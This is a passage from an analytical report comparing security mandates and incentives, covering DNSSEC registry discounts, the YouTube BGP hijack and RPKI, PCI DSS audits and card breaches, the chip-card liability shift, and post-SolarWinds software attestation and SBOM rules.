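The rate later rose a great deal. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) found signatures on about 88% of the .gov zones it measured. But *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020), a study of organisations that issue emergency alerts, found DNSSEC on fewer than 10% of their .gov names. The study treats those names as subject to M-08-23, but that mandate covered only federal agencies. Many American alerting authorities are counties and cities, so the low figure probably reflects the mandate's limited scope more than disobedience.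 Neither figure gives a reliable current rate for .gov as a whole.

Owners of .com names had no order to sign them with DNSSEC. Verisign, the .com registry, reported that 4.3% of the names were signed in September 2023, according to CircleID (2023), a news site for the domain industry. Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025), a December 2025 analysis of .com and other generic domains, still found DNSSEC on only a tiny fraction of names. The government's order took effect slowly and was weakly enforced, but federal agencies still signed a far larger share of their names than owners who had no order.

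### Registries that paid for signatures

DNSSEC signing rates vary widely between top-level domains, even though the technology is the same. At the end of 2016, 0.7% of .com names had published DNSSEC keys, compared with 51.6% in .nl and 46.7% in Sweden's .se. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, took these figures from daily records of every name in five top-level domains. To find out what owners faced, they also bought names from the 20 most popular registrars and tried to get each one signed.

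Only three of the 20 registrars would sign names whose DNS servers they ran. This should have been the easiest case, since the registrar controls the keys and can send the fingerprint straight to the registry. Price and effort mattered. OVH signed names free for customers who asked, and 25.9% of the names it managed had DNSSEC. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and 0.02% of the names it managed had it.

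Customers who ran their own DNS servers had to get a fingerprint of their domain's key to the registrar. Eleven of the 20 registrars accepted one, but only two of those checked that it matched the key. One support agent on a web chat installed the researchers' fingerprint on a stranger's domain. About 40% of Cloudflare customers who switched on DNSSEC never got the fingerprint to their registrar, so resolvers could not verify their domains' signatures.

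The Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars a discount for each correctly signed name, worth €0.28 a year in the Netherlands and 10 kronor, about $1.10, in Sweden. CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012) reports that an early Swedish discount of 2.5% had almost no effect, but when the registry doubled it to 5%, the number of signed names jumped from 4,000 to 172,000 practically overnight. NLnet Labs (2018), a Dutch developer of DNS software, points out that discounts this small are worthwhile only for an operator with hundreds of thousands of names. A few operators of that size can sign a large part of a national domain.

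The behaviour of two registrars suggests that a lack of software doesn't explain the low rates elsewhere. Loopia in Sweden and KPN in the Netherlands also signed records in other domains, but by default they sent the fingerprint only for names in their own country's domain, where they could earn the discount. They were able to send it for other domains too, and did so on request when Chung and colleagues bought .com names from them and ran the DNS servers elsewhere.

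Some registrars also signed names they weren't paid to sign. In March 2015 the Dutch registrar PCExtreme raised the signed share of its .com, .net and .org names from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. SIDN engineer Marco Davids says that signing rose in .com after another Dutch registrar, TransIP, turned on DNSSEC to earn the .nl discount. Once a registrar has automated signing for one top-level domain, extending it to others can take little extra work.

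The Dutch and Swedish registries also tested signed names every day, and a registrar with too many errors could lose future discounts. Testing helped registrars find their mistakes, and in the Netherlands the share of signed names with errors fell from 0.48% in late 2012 to 0.21% in early 2014, according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*. The Dutch registry later raised the standard by restricting the discount to names signed with modern algorithms.

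Norway's registry, Norid, announced in *Last chance for discount on DNSSEC signing* that it would give its last discount, 3 kroner per signed name, for December 2017. More than half of Norwegian names were still signed in July 2026, over eight years after the discount ended, according to Norid's *Domain name security*. A few large registrars had made signing part of their standard service, while most of the others had signed only a few percent of their names or none. Domeneshop, the country's largest registrar, had signed 90% of its Norwegian names, and GoDaddy 3%.

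| Domain | Share signed | Date | Pressure to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 4.3% | September 2023 | None |
| .gov | About 88% of zones measured | 2016 | Federal order without a stated penalty |
| .se (Sweden) | 46.7% | December 2016 | Discount |
| .nl (Netherlands) | Nearly 60% | December 2022 | Discount |
| .no (Norway) | More than half | July 2026 | Discount until 2017 |

The Dutch figure comes from SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*, which says the share was rising by only one or two percentage points a year. Discounts persuaded the large registrars quickly but had much less effect on the rest. The countries that offered discounts also had unusually active registries, which trained registrars and funded free software, so the discounts may not fully explain the high rates. Still, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) and SIDN both give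 price as the main reason.

### The hijack of YouTube

On February 24, 2008, Pakistan's internet providers were under a government order to block YouTube. Providers usually block a site by filtering traffic to its addresses. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) describes how Pakistan Telecom instead set up its own destination for YouTube's addresses, so that its customers' requests would never leave the country.

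Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach through announcements in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). In 2008 a network generally had no way to verify these announcements. That year, YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses when Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block because it is normally more precise. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reports in *YouTube Hijacking* that Pakistan Telecom's provider in Hong Kong, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet. Refice's *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking* puts the outage at a little over two hours.

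*Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube* (2008) lists similar earlier accidents from 1997, 2005 and 2006. Specialists already knew of several remedies, which CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* went through. PCCW Global could have accepted only announcements for addresses that its customer was entitled to use, but every provider would have had to keep such a filter up to date. There were also proposals for cryptographic versions of BGP, but engineers worried that checking the signatures would overload routers.

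### Signed routes

RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) avoids that problem by moving the cryptography out of the router. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. Other networks run a program that downloads all the statements, checks the signatures and gives their routers a plain list. A router compares each announcement with the list and classifies it as valid if it matches a statement, invalid if it conflicts with one, and "not found" if no statement covers the addresses.

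If YouTube had signed a statement for its 1,024 addresses, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid because it came from the wrong network. But the statement would have helped only if PCCW Global, or the networks it connected to, had rejected invalid routes.

That dependence slowed adoption at first. The regional registries that hand out internet addresses opened their signing services in 2011 and 2012, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the main specifications in 2012. For several years hardly any large networks rejected invalid routes, so a signature gave its owner little protection. Networks had little reason to check routes while most were unsigned, and checking risked cutting off customers because of someone else's error.

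In February 2019, AT&T began dropping invalid routes that it received from other large networks. These are routes that conflict with a signed statement of which network may announce them. NTT and Telia, which carry traffic between many smaller networks, were doing the same by 2020. Signed statements covered fewer than one in five IPv4 routes when AT&T acted and passed half in May 2024. *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (Osterweil, 2026), a presentation by a Verisign scientist, puts the share at 61.3% in March 2026. Another 38.0% of routes had no statement, and about 0.9% conflicted with one.

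RPKI protects against a network that announces someone else's addresses as its own, which is what usually happens in accidents like Pakistan Telecom's. It does much less against a deliberate attacker, because its statements cover only the last network on a route. An attacker can put YouTube's network number at the end of a false path and pass the check. RPKI also doesn't stop a network from passing on a genuine route that it should have kept to itself. Another standard, BGPsec, signs every step of the path, but it gives little protection until all the networks along the path use it, and almost no networks do.

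The signing system can also cause outages. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to the RIPE NCC account of Orange España, a Spanish phone company, and published false statements about the company's addresses. Networks that checked RPKI then rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost internet access for several hours.

### Why routes overtook names

One explanation for the gap is that large networks enforced RPKI and address holders had convenient tools. The tools were certainly better. An address holder can log in to its regional registry's website, choose a block of addresses and enter the number of the network that may announce it. The registry keeps the keys and renews the signatures, so nobody has to copy a key's fingerprint from one company to another, and the holder never has to change a key by hand.

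But the registries offered these hosted tools years before most address holders used them. Coverage rose fastest after large networks started rejecting invalid routes. That timing supports the enforcement explanation, though it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the industry campaigns for safer routing in the same years.

Unlike Chrome, AT&T and the others made signing more useful without making it compulsory. Networks that reject invalid routes still accept unsigned ones, just as validating resolvers accept unsigned names, so a holder who does nothing stays connected in both systems. But a false route can't travel far once the networks in the middle of the internet refuse it, so signing a route protects its owner almost everywhere. With DNSSEC, validating resolvers protect only their own users, who are about a third of all internet users.

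DNSSEC may yet get tools as convenient as RPKI's. Several national registries, including those of Sweden, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, can now automatically pick up a new fingerprint from a domain's own records if it is signed with the key already in use. APNIC reports that these systems work but that .com cannot adopt one without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Internet engineers published common guidelines for such systems in 2026. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026), by the IT manager Ramil Mastiyev, argues that DNSSEC most needs automation, because signing a domain means maintaining it indefinitely and no browser maker will do that work for the owner.

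Automating DNSSEC will probably reduce errors more than it raises demand. Dutch and Swedish registrars signed around half of all names before most registries had automatic updates, because a discount for signing gave them a reason to build their own systems. Mastiyev's survey of 905 domains also suggests that skill is not the main obstacle. Large cloud companies had signed 20.4% of their domains, compared with 33.8% for governments outside the United States. Mastiyev attributes the gap to institutional habit, but official policy could explain some of it, since Norway recommends DNSSEC to its public agencies.

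A rival explanation is that encrypted web connections made DNSSEC less necessary. If an attacker poisons a resolver and sends a customer to a fake bank, the fake site still needs a certificate for the bank's name, and without one the browser shows a warning. People made this argument within weeks of Kaminsky's disclosure, and eWeek reported his reply that certificates were not a "panacea". Certificate authorities often use the DNS to confirm that an applicant controls a domain, so an attacker who can deceive the authority's resolver may obtain a real certificate. Geoff Huston of APNIC likewise thinks trustworthy names are still valuable in supporting encrypted connections.

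Encryption could explain why owners needed to be paid to sign their domains. Most already had some protection against a fake site, and browser makers never adopted TLSA records, which would have given signed domains a visible advantage on the web. Random ports had also made Kaminsky's attack much harder, which made signing less urgent. But encryption cannot explain why .nl had more than 70 times the signing rate of .com in 2016, since Dutch and American sites relied on the same browsers and certificate authorities.

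The same argument is weaker for routes. Encryption can stop a network that hijacks YouTube's traffic from impersonating YouTube, but the videos still don't load. Pakistan Telecom's mistake caused an outage that no certificate could have prevented. Companies also have a direct reason to sign their routes, because they are the ones that would otherwise go offline.

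## Payment card thefts, audits and chip cards

The Dutch and Swedish registries had to pay companies to sign names. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have more power, because shops must accept their rules to take their cards. The networks enforce these rules through banks. The shop's bank, called the acquiring bank, collects its card payments and answers to the networks for the shop's conduct. The customer's bank, called the issuing bank, supplies the card. Companies called processors often carry the payment data between shops, banks and networks.

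Card networks used their contracts to impose two very different mandates. The first, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), sets out how businesses must protect card data, and large businesses prove each year that they comply. The second, which took effect in American shops in October 2015, made a shop pay for certain frauds if it could not read chip cards.

### The rules before the thefts

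In 2001 Visa introduced a security programme for companies that handled its cards. By January 1, 2005, Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover had agreed on a single standard, PCI DSS, according to *Statement of David B. Watson* (2005), testimony to Congress by the chairman of Merrick Bank. The standard therefore existed before the thefts at CardSystems, TJX, Heartland and Target came to light. In 2006 the networks set up a council to maintain it.

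PCI DSS has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and keeping logs of who has had access to them. By 2009 these had grown into more than 225 detailed requirements and 525 tests, according to the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). A large merchant or processor goes through roughly these steps:

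1. It identifies the systems that store, process or transmit card data, and the systems connected to them.
2. It hires an assessor from a list of companies approved by the council. Small merchants can instead certify themselves, as software suppliers later did after the SolarWinds breach.
3. The assessor tests a sample of the systems and writes a report.
4. The acquiring bank or the card network receives the result. The merchant or processor repeats the assessment a year later.

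If a merchant doesn't comply, the network can fine its acquiring bank, which can pass the fine on to the merchant. The network can also stop the merchant from taking cards. From October 2007, Visa gave acquiring banks lower transaction fees only if their merchants complied. It also offered $20 million in rewards to large merchants. By 2009, about 90% of large American merchants had passed an assessment.

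Compliance was expensive. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, cites a forecast that the largest merchants would spend an average of almost $3 million each on it in 2008.

### Certified companies that lost card data

CardSystems, a processor in Arizona, passed its assessment in June 2004 under Visa's older programme. In May 2005 it discovered that an intruder had stolen card data. The breach may have exposed as many as 40 million accounts, though investigators confirmed the theft of data on only about 263,000 cards. Since 1998, CardSystems had been keeping transaction data that the networks' rules required it to delete. Watson could not explain why the assessor had not objected.

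TJX, an American retail group, failed nine of the 12 PCI requirements when intruders first broke into its systems in 2005, according to Dark Reading's *Visa Gave TJX a Pass on PCI in 2005*. That December, before anyone had discovered the theft, Visa agreed to suspend fines until the end of 2008 if TJX kept working on its security, as eWeek reported from court documents. TJX initially said 45.7 million card numbers had been stolen.

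Visa fined TJX's acquiring bank $880,000 in 2007. Under a later settlement, Visa agreed to suspend some fines and rescind another of $500,000, partly to leave more money for the banks whose cards thieves had stolen, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. TJX agreed to pay as much as $40.9 million in the settlement (American Banker, *TJX Cos. Agrees To Pay As Much As $40.9M In Data Breach*). After the theft, Minnesota passed a law that let financial institutions sue merchants for losses from a breach (American Banker, *Data Security Is Fast Becoming a Matter of Law*).

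Heartland, one of the largest American payment processors, went years without noticing a flaw in a web form. Intruders exploited it in late 2007, then took almost six months to get from the company's office network to its payment network. Assessors certified Heartland several times while the flaw was there. By August 2009 the breach had cost the company more than $32 million. Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant processors but did not penalise merchants that continued to use it.

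The American retailer Target passed a payment card security audit in September 2013. From November 27, malware on its tills copied the data on about 40 million cards, according to its finance chief's testimony to the Senate (Mulligan, 2014, *Testimony of John Mulligan*).

| Company | Assessment passed | Theft or intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| CardSystems | June 2004 | Signs of intrusion from April 2004, theft found May 2005 |
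| Hannaford, a grocery chain | February 28, 2008 | Company told of stolen card numbers on February 27, 2008 |
| Heartland | April 2008, among others | Intrusion from late 2007, announced January 2009 |
| Target | September 2013 | Theft from November 27, 2013 |

### Who pays the assessor

CardSystems chose and paid the company that assessed it, as is normal under PCI DSS. This arrangement gives assessors a reason to be lenient, because a client that fails may hire someone else the next year. Audits of AI developers can have the same problem.

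Trustwave, which certified Target, had also cleared at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, including Heartland, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the newspaper that the assessment system was "rife with conflicts of interest". Trustwave also sold security services to merchants and had close commercial ties with large processors.

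Seven failures do not show that Trustwave was worse than its competitors. It had done thousands of assessments, most with no known breach afterwards. Visa and Mastercard keep the list of merchants and their assessors secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how often each assessor's clients are breached. Without that figure, a merchant has little reason to pay more for a stricter assessor.

In 2008, the council began a quality programme in which its staff read assessors' reports to confirm that the assessors had completed and documented every test. This kind of review can catch careless reports but may miss careless inspections. Lawsuits could also put pressure on assessors. Merrick Bank, which handled payments for CardSystems' merchants, sued Savvis, which it held responsible for the CardSystems assessment. Merrick said it had paid about $16 million to the card networks after the theft. InfoLawGroup's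 *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) calls this one of the first known cases of its kind.

### The networks' defence

Majka (2009), Visa's head of fraud control, told Congress in *Prepared testimony of W. Joseph Majka* that he knew of no company that had suffered a breach while fully complying with PCI DSS. He said some breached companies had passed an earlier assessment, but investigators had always found gaps that contributed to the theft. Robert Russo, the council's director, compared an assessment to a fire insurer's inspection of a house, where the smoke detectors may work that day but the owner still has to replace the batteries.

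The certificates given to CardSystems and Hannaford were probably wrong on the day they were issued. CardSystems was already breaking the rule on stored data when the assessor visited, and Hannaford received its certificate while thieves were inside its network. A company can also pass and then let its security slip, but that does not explain the CardSystems case.

The networks' claim is also hard to test, because most companies have at least one gap most of the time. Verizon, a telecoms company with a large security consulting business, has published compliance figures for years. Its consultants check companies some months before their annual assessment is due, and count them as fully compliant only if every control is in place.

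| Year measured | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20.0% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2023 | At most 47.6% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Digital Transactions, those for 2015 and 2016 from Information Security Buzz, and the 2019 figure from Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The 2017 figure is derived from the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The council responded there to the decline by pointing out that it does not enforce the standard. For 2023, Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives results for each requirement separately. Only 47.6% of companies fully met the requirement for regular security testing, so at most 47.6% can have met all 12 requirements. Verizon studies companies it assesses, and the mix changes from year to year,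 so some of the rises and falls may reflect different clients.

These results weaken the card networks' defence. Investigators would find gaps at many breached companies even if PCI DSS did nothing to prevent theft. Target warned in government filings that it expected investigators to find gaps, because they nearly always do after a breach.

Comparing breached companies with others is more informative. In Verizon's 2017 report, breached companies had lower compliance on 10 of the 12 requirements. eWeek reported that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed breach had the required monitoring in place at the time. This suggests the controls help when companies maintain them, though investigators who know a theft occurred may look harder for faults.

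Some evidence suggests that PCI DSS reduced the amount of card data available to steal. Majka told the hearing that thieves used to find three to five years of card data on a company's servers but no longer did, because merchants had deleted data they were not allowed to keep. The later thefts at Hannaford, Heartland and Target fit this account, since the intruders captured data as it moved through the companies' systems.

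But the networks had not measured how much of the improvement came from the standard. At the hearing, neither Majka nor Russo could give a figure when asked for hard evidence that PCI DSS had reduced breaches or fraud. The council later pointed to historically low fraud rates, but the networks had also improved their software for spotting suspicious payments. Retailers complained that they still had to keep card numbers to answer customers' disputes, although Visa denied requiring it.

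### Chip cards and the liability shift

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies that data onto a blank card can use the card in any shop that reads stripes. A chip contains a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase. The key never leaves the chip, so a thief who records one purchase cannot make a working copy from the recording.

Britain moved to chip cards about a decade before the United States. British losses from card fraud in shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to figures presented to the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2009. American companies had held back because of the cost of replacing cards, terminals and software, which one consultancy estimated at more than $10 billion.

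Visa began the American move to chip cards in 2011, more than two years before the Target theft. The theft gave shops a reason to switch faster. Target told the Senate in February 2014 that it was speeding up its investment in chip cards and terminals. This fits Kingdon's account, in which solutions are developed before the problem gets attention.

The card networks changed who would pay for counterfeit fraud from October 1, 2015, but did not order shops to buy chip terminals. Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a customer's chip card onto a blank card and uses it to buy a $600 television at a shop that has only a stripe reader. The payment goes through, and the customer later disputes it.

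Before the change, the customer's bank would normally have borne the $600 loss. The shop had little reason to buy a chip terminal, because the bank would have got most of the benefit. After the change, the network charged the $600 to the shop's acquiring bank, which could recover it from the shop. The loss would have stayed with the customer's bank if the shop had installed a chip terminal, or if the bank had never given the customer a chip card. The change therefore gave shops a reason to install chip terminals and banks a reason to issue chip cards.

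A shop could ignore the switch to chip cards without failing an audit. A café with few counterfeit purchases might sensibly wait, while an electronics shop had much more to lose because its goods are easy to resell. Under PCI DSS, a business has less freedom to match its spending to its own risk.

### What happened to fraud

Chip terminals spread quickly. According to Visa, the number of American merchant locations using them rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million, or 68% of storefronts, in December 2018. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that small and medium-sized businesses made up 82% of the merchants with chip terminals at the end of 2016.

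The figure in Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) covers only shops that had adopted chips. Visa counted a location as fully chip-enabled only if it passed a 75% threshold for in-person card payments, which excluded the shops slowest to adopt chips. In the first year, counterfeit fraud fell by 52% at chip-enabled shops but by only 14% across all merchants, because most locations still had no chip terminal and thieves could use counterfeit cards there.

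Fuel pumps stayed vulnerable longer. Replacing the card reader in a pump is slower and more expensive than replacing one on a counter, so the networks gave filling stations until October 2017 to make the change. They later moved the deadline to October 2020, then to April 2021 after the pandemic disrupted the work. Until then, the customer's bank generally still paid for counterfeit fraud at the pump.

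Thieves also moved to places that chips did not protect. Fraud within Britain fell by 32% between 2006 and 2007, but counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% because criminals used copied cards in countries that still relied on stripes. Other fraud moved online, where buyers type in a card number and no terminal reads the chip. Credit Union Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) warned, six years before the American deadline, that online fraud often grew rapidly in countries that adopted chips. The Federal Reserve later found the same pattern in the United States, where in-person card fraud fell between 2015 and 2016 while remote fraud rose. Online shopping was also growing, so chips were probably not the only cause.

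The 80% fall is therefore good evidence that chips stopped counterfeiting where shops used them, but it overstates the fall in total card fraud.

### A yearly audit and a price on each sale

A PCI DSS assessment gives a company a strong reason to be ready when the assessor arrives, but much less reason to check its logs during the other 11 months. In its 2015 report, Verizon found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing (Violino, 2015). Verizon later described many companies as taking a "fire and forget" approach to their controls.

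The liability shift gave shops a reason to use the chip terminal at every sale. A network can see from the payment record whether a terminal read a chip or a stripe, so it need not rely on an assessor hired by the shop. A single disputed purchase is also enough to trigger the penalty, whereas under PCI DSS the largest costs usually come after a major breach, which a company may think will never happen.

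Prices of this kind could not easily replace all of PCI DSS, because no payment record shows whether a company reads its logs or has removed a former employee's account. The comparison also favours chips because a shop could adopt them largely by buying one device, while PCI DSS required hundreds of separate controls. The better results for chips may be due as much to that device as to the liability rule.

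David Hogan of the National Retail Federation told the 2009 hearing that the card networks had already made online merchants fully liable for disputed charges. Those merchants were paying for fraudulent sales years before 2015, yet online fraud continued to grow. They had nothing as simple as the chip for checking that the person typing in a number held the card. Making someone pay for a failure probably works best when they can also buy an effective fix.

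### PCI DSS in 2026

PCI DSS is still in force more than 20 years after the networks agreed on it, and the council continues to revise it. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and added no requirements to version 4.0. Version 4.0 gave companies until March 31, 2025, to meet 51 of its new requirements, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

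Some of the new requirements respond to theft from online shops. Criminals can tamper with a small program on a payment page and copy card numbers as customers type them, before the shop can encrypt them. Merchants must now keep an inventory of the programs on those pages and authorise each one. Version 4.0 also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose, and lets companies design some of their own controls if they can show that these work.

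The PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on the current version of its standard between June 3 and July 20, 2026 (*Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions*, 2026). That June, it also published guidance for companies that design their own controls. Large merchants still prove their compliance once a year, and still choose and pay the assessor.

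## SolarWinds and the rules for software suppliers

After the SolarWinds breach, the American government required its software suppliers only to sign a form, whereas large merchants have to pay an assessor to confirm that they protect card data. The government dropped the requirement in January 2026, less than two years after the form came out. Some other rules that followed the breach have lasted longer, especially those that agencies apply to their own networks.

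### The tampered update

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company's systems in 2019. In early 2020 they planted malicious software on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. When the server built a new version, the malicious software swapped in an altered source file containing a back door, then restored the original. The programmers saw nothing wrong in their code, and SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its own certificate.

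As many as 18,000 customers installed a tampered SolarWinds update. The intruders then broke further into a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020 after its staff asked an employee about an unfamiliar phone registered to his or her account. The intruders had registered the phone to approve their own logins.

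The customers had followed the usual advice to install updates promptly and accept only signed ones. But the signature showed only that an update came from SolarWinds, not that the company's build server had not been compromised. In response, President Joe Biden tried to make suppliers build software more safely and to make federal agencies better at noticing intruders who had already got in.

### One order, many mandates

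Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after FireEye's discovery. The order called for guidance on secure software development and for suppliers to attest that they followed it. It promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. It also required agencies to add multi-factor login, monitor individual computers for signs of intrusion and keep better logs.

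The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 115 provisions in the order. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), 55 of them required three central agencies to lead or oversee the work, and those agencies had fully completed 49 by March 2024. They had completed 16 of the 17 requirements on software suppliers. But GAO mostly checked whether officials had issued the guidance and definitions the order called for. The government did not publish the suppliers' form until that March, and agencies did not yet have to collect it.

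Biden's order appears to be still in force, although some vendors' websites describe it as rescinded. President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 amended two other executive orders but not this one (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 the budget office rescinded two of its own memoranda, which had carried out part of Biden's order. Those memoranda had required agencies to collect the forms, which probably explains the mistake. Agencies no longer have that duty, although no president has revoked the instruction that led to it.

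### A signature from every supplier

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write the guidance. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how a company prepares its staff and tools, protects its code from tampering, looks for flaws before release and deals with those found later. It describes what a supplier should achieve and mostly leaves the method to the supplier.

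Young (2022), in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, turned the guidance into a mandate. This was the budget office's memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to use only software from producers that could attest to following the framework. The process had four main steps:

1. The agency made an inventory of its outside software, with a separate list of "critical" products.
2. It asked each producer for a signed statement, which could cover a single product or a whole product line.
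3. A producer that could not attest to some practice had to name it, describe what it did instead and write a plan to close the gap. If the agency found these documents satisfactory, it could use the software anyway.
4. The agency kept the statement on file, unless the producer had published it.

An agency could also choose to demand an independent assessment or technical evidence. Existing software was exempt until its next major version. The budget office could grant extensions and, in exceptional circumstances, waivers.

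Young gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, 120 days to write the form, and told agencies to collect statements for critical software by June 2023. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) came out on March 11, 2024, a year and a half after the memorandum, and the deadline for critical software moved to June 8, 2024. The government still had not finished the matching change to its procurement rules, so the Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gave that department's buyers interim instructions.

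Software companies used the delay to ask for changes. Early drafts of the form required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign it. An industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, argued that this would burden large vendors with many forms to sign, and CISA agreed to let a designated employee sign instead, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The change was practical, but it also made it easier for top management to avoid asking whether the statement was true.

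On the form, suppliers mainly promised to protect the systems they built software on, to make a good-faith effort to keep their code and components trustworthy, to record where components came from, and to check for flaws with automated tools. The promise about build systems addressed what had gone wrong at SolarWinds. But SolarWinds did not know that intruders were on its build server, so one of its executives could have signed the form in good faith in the summer of 2020, while the company was sending customers software that contained the back door.

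### The plan to check the forms

On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025). The order acknowledged that some suppliers committed to security practices and still left well-known flaws unfixed. To check suppliers' claims, it would have them send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence and a list of their federal customers. CISA would confirm that every attestation was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results with the suppliers' names and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

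Anyone could have seen which suppliers failed, unlike with PCI DSS assessments of merchants. A supplier that failed publicly could also have lost private-sector customers.

CISA's checks on suppliers' answers depended on a change to the procurement rules, which the government had not made when Trump's order of June 2025 deleted the whole plan. Trump kept the parts of Biden's order that asked NIST to improve its guidance for suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* pointed out at the time that the deleted plan would have added to a process the government had never fully put in place.

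### Who found the forms burdensome

The budget office ended the mandate on January 23, 2026, with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, Vought (2026) complained that Young's memorandum had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes," put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may continue to use the form.

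Steve Lipner of SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, replied that its members had not found attestation "especially burdensome". He argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly be following the practices already and would only have to say so. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. Lipner also warned that suppliers would waste time if each agency now wrote its own requirements. In *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, the law firm Mayer Brown likewise expects that contractors will have to follow each agency's rules separately.

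Vought and Lipner were partly talking about different groups. Lipner did not speak for agencies, which had to list their software, chase suppliers for forms and store the answers, or for small suppliers without a security programme. Compliance could mean real work for those suppliers, though improving them was one purpose of the rule. Vought gave no figures for the cost.

Lipner's defence also shows why the mandate was weak. Because the government asked for no proof, signing took little effort for a good supplier, but it took just as little for a careless one willing to take a legal risk. Vought was right that nobody had shown that the forms worked. But seven months earlier, the administration he served had cancelled the checks that might have settled the question.

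There seems to be no public case of an agency refusing or removing a product because of a supplier's form. This is weak evidence that the forms had no effect, because agencies kept many of them private and had to withhold suppliers' plans for closing gaps from the public. An agency may have quietly dropped a supplier, and some companies may have improved their practices before they signed. There also appear to be no public figures on how many suppliers signed or how many statements were accurate. Based on what is known, the attestation fits the definition of paperwork, but it didn't last long enough for a firm verdict.

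### What is in an SBOM

Most software contains a lot of other people's code. Programmers use free components for common jobs such as reading dates or drawing charts, and those components often contain other components. An SBOM lists a program's components in a standard format, usually SPDX or CycloneDX, so that computers can search it. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows part of the SBOM for deepface, a face-recognition program. One entry gives a component's name (facenet-pytorch), version (2.5.3), author, licence (MIT) and a standard address that identifies the package.

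Another part of the Commerce Department had been working on SBOMs with industry since 2018, before the SolarWinds breach, so Biden's staff had a proposal ready to use. But the proposal was a poor match for the breach. The intruders altered SolarWinds' own code rather than adding a suspicious component, so an accurate SBOM for Orion would have looked normal.

SBOMs were much better suited to the next big incident. In December 2021 the public learned of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line into, for example, a login box. When the program recorded the line, Log4j treated part of it as an instruction, fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j.

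Suppose an insurance company runs 400 products, including a claims program with this SBOM:

| Component | Version | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Web framework | 5.3.9 | The claims program |
| Report writer | 3.1 | The claims program |
| log4j-core | 2.14.1 | The report writer |

If the insurer had an SBOM for every product, it could search all of them for the flawed versions of log4j-core, find the claims program in minutes and disconnect it until the supplier sent a fix. Without SBOMs, its staff would have to write to hundreds of suppliers and scan the servers themselves. The search would miss the claims program if its supplier had listed only the components the program used directly, because the SBOM would then include the report writer but not the Log4j inside it.

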